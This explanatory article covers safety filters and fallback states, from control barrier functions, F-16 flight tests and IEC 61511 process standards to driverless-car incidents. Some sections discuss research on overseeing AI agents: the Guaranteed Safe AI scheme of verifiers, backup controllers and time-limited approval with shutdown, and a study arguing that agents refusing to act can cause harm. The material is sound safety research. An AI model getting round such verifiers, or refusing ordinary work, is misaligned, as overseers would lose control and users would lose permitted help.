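The proof depends on choosing h well. If the designer had used the distance d alone, its rate of change would be −v whatever the brakes were doing, so the inequality would give no braking command. All real equipment has limits, which make it hard to find an h for which a permitted command always exists.

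### Plans that always end safely

In model predictive control, a computer plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, then plans again. To make this safe, designers require every plan to end inside a controlled invariant set.

Suppose the car's sensors detect 60 metres of clear road. The car can plan to hold 20 m/s for one second, covering 20 metres, and then brake to a stop in the remaining 40. A tenth of a second later, the sensors check the road again. If they detect more clear road, the car makes a new plan that brakes later. If the planner fails or fog hides the road, the car carries out the rest of the old plan and stops within the original 60 metres. An aircraft's plan could end with it circling clear of high ground.

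Once the controller has one safe plan, it will always have another, because it can follow the old plan to its end and then stay in the invariant set. The braking at the end of the car's plan is a backup that the car may never use, but keeping it available limits how fast the car can go.

### What the proofs assume

All three methods rely on a model of the process, limits on outside disturbances, equipment that carries out commands, and a correct estimate of the current state. The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions is wrong and the car starts braking when its computer estimates the distance at 40 metres, the last safe point to do so.

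| Assumption | How it fails | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right: the brakes give 5 m/s² | A wet road halves the braking | 14 m/s |
| Disturbances stay within limits: the road is level | The road slopes down by 5 per cent | 6 m/s |
| The equipment works: the brakes act at once | The brakes act half a second late | 10 m/s |
| The state estimate is right: the wall is 40 m away | The sensor reads 5 m too far | 7 m/s |

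Engineers can allow for errors by shrinking the safe set. For a car designed for wet roads, they would assume braking at 2.5 m/s² and keep 80 metres clear in all weather. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves for one simulated vehicle that a backup controller works for every value of some uncertain quantities within a specified range. The range is still an assumption, and the proof does not cover values outside it.

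False measurements are particularly dangerous because the safety function acts on them too, as it did on Qantas Flight 72. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the pairing of an untrusted component with a verifiable one to perception, where a learned system may fail to detect an obstacle and so never trigger even a proven braking controller.

Once a process has left its safe set, the safety proofs no longer apply. There may be no command that satisfies the barrier inequality, and the planner may find no plan that ends safely. Designers have to add a last resort, such as full braking, that limits the damage but does not guarantee safety.

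### Flight tests on an F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. In September 2024 they tested a filter called Guardrails on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits.

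Guardrails does not store the whole safe set. It starts from a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and simulates it from the aircraft's current state. The state is safe if the simulated aircraft stays within every limit during the turn and completes it in the time allowed. The smallest margin along the way serves as h. The filter then mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

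The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises smoothly to 1 as the margin falls to zero.

The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between them without taking full control. In other tests, the pilot flew at an invisible fence and kept trying to turn into it, while the filter held the aircraft parallel to the fence.

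Guardrails kept its acceleration commands within 4 g, but the measured acceleration exceeded that limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model allowed for. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. In a steady 10 m/s wind, the 440-metre circle from the earlier example would drift about 550 metres each lap.

The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. No limit covered this, so Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. A filter protects only against the hazards its designers specified. The tests are good evidence that the method can run on a real aircraft and keep it within the limits set, but 14 test points with one kind of backup manoeuvre cannot establish a failure rate.

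### Learned safe sets for AI agents

Most filters for AI agents block proposed actions that look harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing to act can itself cause harm, as when an agent driving towards an obstacle declines to steer. Much as control engineers do, they define an agent's safe set as the states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. They trained a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate that set from text descriptions and to choose recovery actions.

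The main test used a simulated car that had to steer around obstacles. Each system steered by itself, and the general-purpose models had no special training for the task.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained controller given the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

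Another experiment shows that a backup controller must take over early enough to help. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash and paired it with a recovery controller that succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs when it steered throughout. The pair did little better than the unprotected agent, because by the time the monitor raised the alarm it was often too late to prevent a crash. Using the monitor to stop the run gave the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

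They also tested a shopping agent that had to bring a cart within a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. A cart is recoverable, and so in the safe set, if it would cost no more than $50 without its five most expensive items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, so this test does not show that ReGuard has an advantage over a larger model.

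ReGuard's safe set is an estimate without a proof. It flagged only 56 per cent of the driving actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. Training also required a simulator that could reliably detect whether each run had ended in harm, and many of the tasks people give to agents have no such simulator.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs of this kind for advanced AI. In this scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm. The AI's outputs take effect only if they pass the verifier.

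If monitoring shows that the world model is wrong, the operator may want to disable the AI, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this can itself be dangerous, for example when the AI is controlling a moving car. They therefore call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For a driverless car, this would be what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The backup has a smaller specification and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings, so it can still work when the main model has failed.

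They also suggest approving the AI for a limited period. If nobody has verified it again by the end, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. The time limit makes the proof easier because errors in the model accumulate. If the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a proven plan is at least 99 per cent likely to be safe over 10 steps, but the guarantee falls to about 37 per cent over 1,000. But for a process with no passive safe state, a time limit helps only if the period is certain to end in a state from which the backup can take over.

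Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, describes a version of Simplex that meets this condition in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier checks only whether the backup could still recover a couple of steps ahead. If it could not, the backup takes over at the next step. This method doesn't require a proof that the advanced controller is safe in general, but it does require knowing what the backup can recover from.

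### A world model for the open internet

To compute a safe set for an agent with a web browser, a designer would need a model of how websites, companies and people respond to the agent's actions. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts web pages. It was trained on more than a million recorded sequences of actions on real websites and can simulate over 30 steps in a row. Agents that practised on its simulated pages did better on standard tests.

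A model can be good enough for training but unfit for defining a safe set. WebWorld predicts a likely next page, but a safe set has to account for every page that might come next. Xiao and colleagues also removed recorded steps in which an action had no visible effect, for example because the page failed to load. That makes sense for training, but a payment request that gets no response is one of the cases a safety function most needs to cover. Errors also build up. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *R-WoM* that language models become unreliable as simulators over long sequences.

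Better predictions may not solve the problem. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge 3,000 predictions from ten models, and the judges found 86.1 per cent plausible. But a plausible prediction can omit an important fact. For example, it may correctly describe a software update installing successfully but omit that the update comes from an unverified source. One model almost never approved an unsafe action, but it recognised none of the cases in which it should have asked the user first. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

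Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which theirs at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because an agent can succeed by reacting to surprises without a model that sets limits on them in advance.

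Ammann adds that a vague model can still be useful. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for a proof, provided the prediction is true. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the scheme shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson also doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

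*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can block all software that behaves in a given dangerous way while letting all other software run. The theorem still allows a cautious filter that also blocks some harmless actions, just as engineers use a safe set smaller than the viability kernel. But the most cautious filter, which blocks everything, would leave a half-finished payment incomplete.

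The two sides disagree less about the open internet than about the proposal as a whole. Ammann thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. An agent with a browser and an email account faces both difficulties. A designer could work out which states are recoverable for an agent that can use only a few services, if every response from those services is documented, including errors and timeouts. No existing model of the open internet would let a designer do this.

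## Safety standards for functions that need power, from 1998

A backup controller can protect a plant only if its designers know which state the process has to reach. Since 1998, international standards have required designers to put that state in writing. IEC 61508, whose first parts appeared that year, covers electronic safety systems in any industry. Its second part, published in 2000, requires designers to describe how each function achieves or maintains a safe state, and to specify whether this takes continuous control and for how long. IEC 61511 adapted these rules to refineries and chemical plants in 2003, and a second edition followed in 2016.

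Most of the rules suit equipment that moves to a safe state when it loses power, but a few clauses cover equipment that needs power to act, such as the pumps that cool a stopped reactor.

### The contents of a specification

Clause 10.3.1 of the 2003 edition, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, lists 27 entries for the specification. They include the safe state, trip point, response time, integrity level, expected causes and frequency of demands, whether the function energises or de-energises to trip, and how operators reset it afterwards. If the function has to survive a major accident, the designer must specify for how long, for example how long a valve must keep working in a fire.

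Another entry covers safe states that are hazardous in combination, such as several vessels relieving into one flare. Suppose the flare can burn 100 tonnes of gas an hour, and six vessels can each send it 30 tonnes an hour. If every relief valve opens when it loses power, a site-wide power cut sends 180 tonnes an hour to the flare and overloads it, even though each vessel has reached its own safe state. Opening the valves one after another would prevent the overload, but a timed sequence needs power.

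Once the safety system has brought the process to a safe state, it must normally keep the process there until someone resets the system. Designers must also provide an emergency stop button that operates the valves and motors without going through the logic solver, unless otherwise stated in the specification. A button wired this way cannot carry out a staged shutdown, so a plant that needs a staged shutdown may connect the button to the logic solver instead, if its hazard analysis team agrees.

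### Circuits that must work when the power fails

Clause 11.2.11 applies to any part of a safety system that does not go to the safe state when it loses power. The designer must do three things:

- detect a break in the circuit
- provide a supplementary supply, such as a battery
- detect a loss of power to the equipment

A common way to detect a broken wire is to send a small current through the circuit all the time. The current is too weak to start the pump, but if a wire breaks, the current stops and the monitor raises an alarm. Staff still have to test the pump, because this check does not show that it would turn if it received full power.

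The 2003 edition also sets a minimum fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults a group of devices can have and still work. At integrity level 2, valves and sensors normally need a fault tolerance of 1, which means two devices, either of which can perform the function alone. If the devices usually fail in the dangerous direction and nothing detects the failure, the designer must add one more. An unmonitored pump starter that usually fails by not starting could therefore need two spares. Designers can drop one device under certain conditions, including a good record in earlier use.

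A plant may also use a general-purpose logic solver at level 2 based on its record, but only if the solver meets a list of conditions, including that it does not use artificial intelligence.

### Repairing a fault while the process runs

Clause 11.3 covers dangerous faults that staff or automatic tests have found. The plant's permitted response depends on whether the equipment has a spare and on the function's operating mode.

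| Faulty equipment | What the plant may do |
|---|---|
| Has a spare, so the function still works | Go to a safe state, or keep running and finish the repair within the time assumed in the reliability calculation |
| No spare, demand mode | Go to a safe state, or keep running during the repair with other measures that reduce the risk at least as much as the function did |
| No spare, continuous mode | Go to a safe state, or stay in one, before the hazardous event can occur |

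Other measures that reduce the risk as much as a level 2 function are hard to find. Having an operator watch the thermometer is not enough, because the operator may fail one time in ten, while a level 2 function fails in fewer than one demand in a hundred.

The rule for continuous mode may be impossible to follow when the process has no passive safe state. If a single pump cools a reactor and that pump stops, the plant loses its only safe state. The designer has to add a second pump so the plant can keep running on one while staff repair the other.

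Going to a safe state can also be the wrong response in demand mode. If the emergency cooling develops a fault while a batch is reacting normally, it may be safest to finish the batch on the normal cooling and not load another.

### Changes in the 2016 edition

The second edition of IEC 61511 replaced the two tables of minimum fault tolerance with one. O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, a handbook summary, notes that the standard also dropped the "safe failure fraction", the share of a device's failures that are either safe or detected. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, reproduce the new table. A level 2 function now needs no spare if demands come no more than once a year, as with a rarely used emergency pump, but it needs one if demands come more often or if the function works continuously, as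 with a pump that must always run.

The IEC also changed the definition of a dangerous failure to one that impedes or disables a given safety action, so the same fault can be dangerous for one function and harmless for another. For example, a valve stuck open is dangerous on a fuel line but not on an emergency cooling line.

The second edition of IEC 61511 introduced the term "compensating measure" for a planned, temporary way of managing risk while the safety system is degraded. According to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, plants need such measures whenever a safety function is out of service for any reason while the hazard is present. The 2003 edition required equal risk reduction only during the repair of certain detected faults.

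A correction from IEC (2016) describes two ways a failed demand-mode function can lead to an accident. The demand can arrive before anyone has found the failure, or after automatic tests have found it but before the process has reached a safe state. Better fault detection therefore does little to prevent accidents in a process with no safe state, unless a spare can take over.

The specification also grew to 29 required entries, according to slides from the automation company ABB (2015), written shortly before publication. One addition is a list of the plant devices that belong to each function.

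### Failure on demand and failure per hour

The standard grades demand-mode functions by their average probability of failure on demand, and continuous-mode functions by how often they fail dangerously.

| Integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
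| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year. A function needed once a year therefore gets roughly the same level on either scale.

Suppose an emergency cooling function has 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour that its automatic tests cannot detect, and staff test it fully once a year. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is close to zero. Just before the next test, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760, or 0.0175. The average is half of that:

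2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088

This is within level 2. But the pump also needs electricity. If power is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, the total is:

0.0088 + 0.005 = 0.0138

The function has dropped to level 1, although the pump, valve and sensor have not changed. If staff test it every six months instead, the equipment's contribution halves and the total falls to 0.0094, just inside level 2.

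A second cooling channel helps less than it seems to. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the formula for two channels when either is enough. Without detected failures and repair time, it reduces to:

((1 − β) × λ × T)² / 3 + β × λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in each channel, T is the time between tests, and β is the share of failures that disable both channels at once. With β at 10 per cent and yearly tests, the result is 0.00096, which just reaches level 3. But if both channels use the same power supply, the total is about 0.006, which reaches only level 2. The supply accounts for five-sixths of that total.

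In continuous mode, the original cooling function would reach only level 1 even with a perfect power supply, because its rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour is in the level 1 range. Testing would not help a system with no spare, since its first dangerous failure could cause the accident.

Emergency cooling has to start on demand and then keep running. Suppose a running pump stops unexpectedly once in 100,000 hours on average. The chance of this happening over eight hours is 0.00008, far smaller than the 0.0088 chance that the pump never starts. Over 30 days it rises to 0.0072, almost as large as the chance that the pump never starts. For a chemical batch, designers can concentrate on starting the pump, but for a nuclear reactor they also need spares and a way to repair them during the emergency.

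### A specification for emergency cooling

Suppose the function protects a batch reactor running at 80 °C. When normal cooling fails, the batch warms at 0.5 °C a minute at first, then faster as it gets hotter. It reaches 85 °C after 8 minutes, 90 °C after 13 and 95 °C after 16, and the vessel bursts after 21. Above 95 °C, the batch produces heat faster than the emergency cooling can remove it.

The main entries in the specification might be:

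| Entry | Emergency cooling function |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Normal cooling fails and the vessel bursts |
| Intermediate safe state | Batch below 95 °C and cooling, with emergency coolant flowing and the stirrer turning |
| Final safe state | Reaction complete, batch below 30 °C, steam and feed valves shut |
| Hazardous combinations | Coolant on while the feed is open; two reactors emptying into one dump tank |
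| Demands | One in five years; a site power cut causes one in four of them |
| Mode and integrity | Starts on demand, at level 2, then runs continuously for eight hours |
| Trip point | 85 °C |
| Parts that need power | Coolant pump and stirrer |
| Parts that work without power | Steam and feed valves spring shut; coolant valve springs open |
| Backup supply | Generator for the motors, with fuel for 24 hours; battery for the logic solver and instruments |
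| Full test | Every six months, including a start on the generator |
| Detected fault | Alarm; load no new batch until staff have repaired it |
| Manual start | A button connected directly to the pump starter |
| Reset | By an operator, after a sample shows that the reaction is complete |

The designer then gives each stage a time limit. The times below are for a site that has lost grid power, which is the slowest case.

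| Stage | Time allowed | Time since normal cooling failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The batch warms to 85 °C | – | 8 min |
| 2. The thermometer catches up and the logic solver confirms the reading | 1 min | 9 min |
| 3. The steam and feed valves shut, and the generator starts | 1 min | 10 min |
| 4. The pump starts, and a flow sensor confirms that coolant is moving | 1 min | 11 min |
| 5. The batch starts to cool | 2 min | 13 min |
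| 6. The pump and stirrer keep running | 8 hours | About 8¼ hours |
| 7. An operator takes a sample and resets the system | No limit | – |

The batch starts to cool 8 minutes before the vessel would burst, but only 3 minutes before it would become too hot for the emergency cooling. Cooling must therefore start within 16 minutes, although the process safety time is 21 minutes. With a trip point of 90 °C, the whole sequence would take 18 minutes. A designer who compared this only with the process safety time would accept it, although the coolant would arrive too late.

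If the flow sensor detects no coolant by the end of stage 4, the logic solver cuts the power that holds a dump valve closed. The valve springs open and the batch drains into a tank of cold liquid in 3 minutes, by minute 14. The same valve opens if the pump stops during stage 6. The dump is a separate safety function and needs its own specification. It cannot safely be stopped once it starts, because closing the valve partway through the dump would leave hot reactants in the vessel with too little liquid for the stirrer to mix. The tank must be large enough for every reactor that might use it at once, since one power cut could disable all their cooling pumps.

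### Functions between demand and continuous mode

Some functions wait for a demand but receive several a year. The 2016 edition calls these high-demand functions. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that designers may grade them by either failure on demand or failures per hour, but have no guidance on which to choose.

Their example is a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. When the pressure gets too high, two to five times a year, a valve must open to let the gas out. If it stays shut, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure. The plant tolerates a failure of both once in 10,000 years, and the figures imply that the mechanical device fails one time in a hundred. With two demands a year, the permitted probability of failure for the valve function is:

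10⁻⁴ / (2 × 0.01) = 0.005

More frequent demands tighten this limit, so staff have to test more often. Lundteigen and colleagues included 20 demands a year only to show the extent of this effect.

| Demands per year | Permitted probability of failure | Integrity level | Tests needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 3 | 36 |

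If the tolerable accident rate were a tenth as high, 20 demands a year would require testing almost every day. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such schedules unrealistic and expect the added wear from frequent testing to make the equipment less reliable.

A limit set in failures per hour does not depend on the demand rate. The function may fail dangerously 0.01 times a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is only level 1. The equipment in the example fails 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, nearly four times the limit, and more frequent testing would not change this. The measure that gives the lower integrity level is therefore the harder one to meet. The example's failure rates are hypothetical but close to those in a standard handbook.

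The first edition of IEC 61508 used a different definition, under which a function was low-demand only if demands came at most once a year and at most twice as often as staff tested it. Lundteigen and colleagues prefer to count each successful response to a demand as a test, in addition to the regular tests, but the industry has no agreed way to do this.

The emergency cooling function is low-demand because it is needed once in five years. It would become high-demand if a new electricity supply failed six times a year and stopped the normal cooling each time. A single pump would then no longer meet the fault tolerance rule for level 2, even if it were as reliable as before.

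### The dispute over energise-to-trip designs

Engineers have traditionally chosen de-energise-to-trip for safety and energise-to-trip to avoid unnecessary stops. In *Energise to trip?*, the consultants Foord and Howard argue that the choice is less clear-cut than it looks, and that the published guidance is only a paragraph or two long. They think energise-to-trip designs can work but are inherently more complex and give engineers more chances to make mistakes. They add that some de-energise-to-trip systems also contain parts that need energy.

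In their failure data, about 90 per cent of relay failures leave the circuit open. In the traditional de-energise-to-trip circuit, an open relay stops the plant, so only the other 10 per cent of failures are dangerous. In an energise-to-trip circuit, an open relay prevents the safety action, so the same relay has nine times as many dangerous failures unless a monitor detects them.

The benefit does not extend to every component. Foord and Howard class about 80 per cent of valve failures as open, mostly valves that let fluid through when they should be shut. Such a failure is dangerous on a fuel line, even if the valve's actuator releases correctly when the power fails. Sensors can also fail dangerously in a de-energise-to-trip design, because many safety functions act on a high reading and a failed transmitter usually sends a low one. A reverse-acting transmitter, whose signal falls as the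 temperature rises, would trip the plant when it failed, but technicians would have to remember that it works backwards.

Consultants also disagree about how much the power supply matters. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* points out that some safety actions, such as starting a pump or injecting an inhibitor, inherently need energy. For these, it recommends including the supply in the failure calculation and testing more often. Kenexis agrees that the calculation should consider power but calls its effect "very often overblown". A plant that loses compressed air, for example, probably loses it at every valve in the area, and the process is likely to move to a safe state by itself.

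Kenexis's argument works where the other valves spring to safe positions and the process has a passive safe state. It fails where losing power creates the hazard. In the cooling example, a site power cut causes one in four demands. An emergency pump that ran only on grid power would fail in all of those, so its probability of failure would be more than 0.25, too high even for level 1. The grid might still be available 99.9 per cent of the time, because what matters is whether the pump has power when the reactor needs it. If the backup generator fails to start one time in 50, the chance of having no power on demand is:

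0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005

This gives the same 0.5 per cent as the earlier calculation. A designer who used the grid's average availability would have missed most of the risk.

De-energise-to-trip cooling also has a drawback, which is that brief voltage dips can trigger it. If dips occur four times a year and a real demand occurs once every five years, the system would release cold water 20 times in response to dips for every real demand. Each unneeded release could ruin a batch, and if the feed stayed open, unreacted material could build up in the cold vessel.

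A designer can combine the two methods by placing a coolant tank above the reactor, with a valve that springs open when it loses power. A short delay, powered by a small battery, keeps the valve closed during brief dips in power. If the tank holds enough coolant for half an hour, staff have that time to try the generator again or connect another one before the pump has to run for the remaining seven and a half hours. If they succeed four times out of five, the contribution from missing power falls from 0.005 to 0.001.

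## Driverless cars and walking robots told to stop, from 2014

A parked car is in a passive safe state, and a driverless car's brakes can bring it to rest in a few seconds. But a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is still a danger to its passengers and to anyone who runs into it, and moving it somewhere safer takes working steering and sensors. A two-legged robot is a harder case because it needs power even to stand.

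### The driver as the backup

For decades, designers could let a car's electronics stop working after a fault, as long as the driver was warned in time. When a cruise control sensor fails, the system switches off and the driver takes over the pedals. When power steering fails, the steering gets heavier, but in most cars a steel shaft still connects the steering wheel to the front wheels.

In January 2014 the engineering body SAE International published *J3016*, which defines levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system prompts them to. At Level 4, the system needs no driver as long as it stays within the conditions it was built for, such as one city in good weather. Under the 2021 edition of *J3016*, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least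 several seconds after prompting the driver to take over.

Google showed a prototype car with no steering wheel or pedals in May 2014. Nobody in such a car can take over, so after a fault the car has to bring itself to a safe state with whatever equipment still works. Stolte and colleagues note that this makes it harder to argue that a Level 4 vehicle is safe, because designers can no longer count the driver as a layer of protection.

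### The minimal risk condition

The 2021 edition of J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or an automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. It calls the response that gets the vehicle there the fallback. A serious fault or leaving the permitted conditions can trigger the fallback, for example when snow starts to fall on a car built for dry roads.

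The definition of "minimal risk condition" requires less than the word "minimal" suggests. SAE International accepts anything from a stop in the car's current path to a drive back to the depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings. A car stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore qualify. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous and interprets it as covering what the vehicle does while stopped as well as where it stops. The latest revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), summarises Level 4 as driving in which no human is needed to mitigate risk. It also states that it is a set of definitions and not a safety standard.

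The 2021 edition covers failure of the fallback. If a fault disables the automated system completely, the vehicle uses a separate function to brake to a controlled stop in its path. The edition calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from a minimal risk condition.

### What UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver has not responded ten seconds after a request to take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, the manoeuvre can begin at once. Amendments in 2022 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes during the manoeuvre.

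At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres during the ten-second wait. It then needs 9 seconds and another 163 metres to stop. Its steering, brakes and sensors therefore have to work for 19 seconds after the request, over more than half a kilometre.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for these manoeuvres in automated vehicles generally, beginning with the straight stop and the in-lane stop. In June 2026, governments approved a first global technical regulation for automated driving systems, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

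### Ranking the places to stop

Suppose a driverless car develops a fault at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway, 3 km before the next exit. It brakes at 4 m/s² if it stops where it is, and slows to 20 m/s if it continues to the exit. The time to reach the shoulder assumes that the car has to find gaps in two lanes of traffic.

| Where the car stops | What must survive the fault | For how long | Risk that remains |
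|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes | 7.5 seconds | Highest: the car may leave its lane, and then blocks traffic |
| In its lane | Brakes, steering and lane detection | 7.5 seconds | High: traffic approaches from behind at full speed |
| On the shoulder | The same, plus sensors to the side and rear | About 30 seconds | Lower: traffic passes close by |
| In a car park off the next exit | Nearly everything, including detection of traffic lights and pedestrians | About 3 minutes | Lowest |

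Stopping in a straight line is adequate only on a straight road. The car travels 112 metres while braking, and on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres it would end up about 6 metres to one side, well outside its lane.

The safest places to stop are the hardest for a damaged car to reach. Suppose a fault has disabled one of two steering channels, and the other fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance of losing it during a three-minute drive to a safer place is about five in a million. If the car instead stops for half an hour in a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, 600 drivers have to notice and avoid it. If one driver in 100,000 fails to, the chance of a crash is 0.6 per cent, more than a thousand times the chance of losing the second steering channel during the drive.

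The comparison reverses if the fault affects what the car can detect. A car that meets one hazard a minute and misses one in a hundred has about a 3 per cent chance of missing a hazard on the way to the car park, so it should stop sooner. The car therefore has to diagnose the fault before choosing where to stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) bases the choice on the surroundings and the vehicle's condition.

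An in-lane stop is also less dangerous at low speed. At 10 m/s on a city street, the car can stop in 2.5 seconds and following traffic has time to react. The main drawback is that the stopped car blocks traffic, which becomes serious if the vehicle behind is a fire engine.

### Cruise, 2 October 2023

A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

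Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes. Their reports came out in January 2024. The software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the vehicle, and was programmed to respond by getting out of traffic. One of the side cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the system did not identify or track her after the impact.

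Those were failures of perception, and the choice of safe state was a separate mistake. The vehicle had already stopped, it had just hit something, and it had no evidence that the space beneath it was clear. A rule requiring it to stay there until it had such evidence would have prevented the dragging, even with the same perception errors.

Pulling over is usually right if the only hazard is other traffic, and the SAE definition also refers only to reducing the risk of a crash. But the hazard to the woman under the vehicle was its movement. Cruise's designers had a safe state for traffic hazards and applied it without checking whether moving the vehicle was itself dangerous.

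Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software to keep them stationary after a collision like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing is unlikely to reveal such a rare event, so designers would have had to find it by asking what each stopping response could do to a person on the ground. California had suspended the company's driverless permits in October, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

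### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked the traffic behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

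Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late. Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the sensors and software could evidently recognise the situation. It promised an update to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they would need confirmation less often.

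The weakness was the choice of intermediate safe state. Waiting at a junction is reasonable if an answer arrives within seconds. Suppose 40 employees can each handle two requests a minute, or 80 in total, and 20 requests arrive each minute on a normal day. If a power cut raises that number to 100, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait seven and a half minutes.

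The power cut both created the demand and overloaded the backup. No single stopped car was very dangerous, but hundreds of them together could delay emergency services on a night when the city might need them. A designer who assesses each car's stopping behaviour separately will miss this problem. Vessels that all vent into one flare present the same problem.

### California's freeway restriction, November 2026

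On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The reasons it gave involved cars that kept going when they should have stopped or turned away. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where workers and equipment were present. Another reason was an attempt to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them.

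Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the two latest incidents to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101. In the second, an officer swerved in front of a Waymo on Interstate 280 to slow it down. None of the published reasons for the ban involves a car that stalled or stopped in a bad place, so the problem seen in the December power cut does not seem to have contributed.

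Waymo had tried to fix the construction-zone problem earlier in the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, covers six incursions in Phoenix in April and seven near San Francisco on a single day in May. In May, the cars drove between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone (a fault in perception), given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway (a fault in the choice of response), or both.

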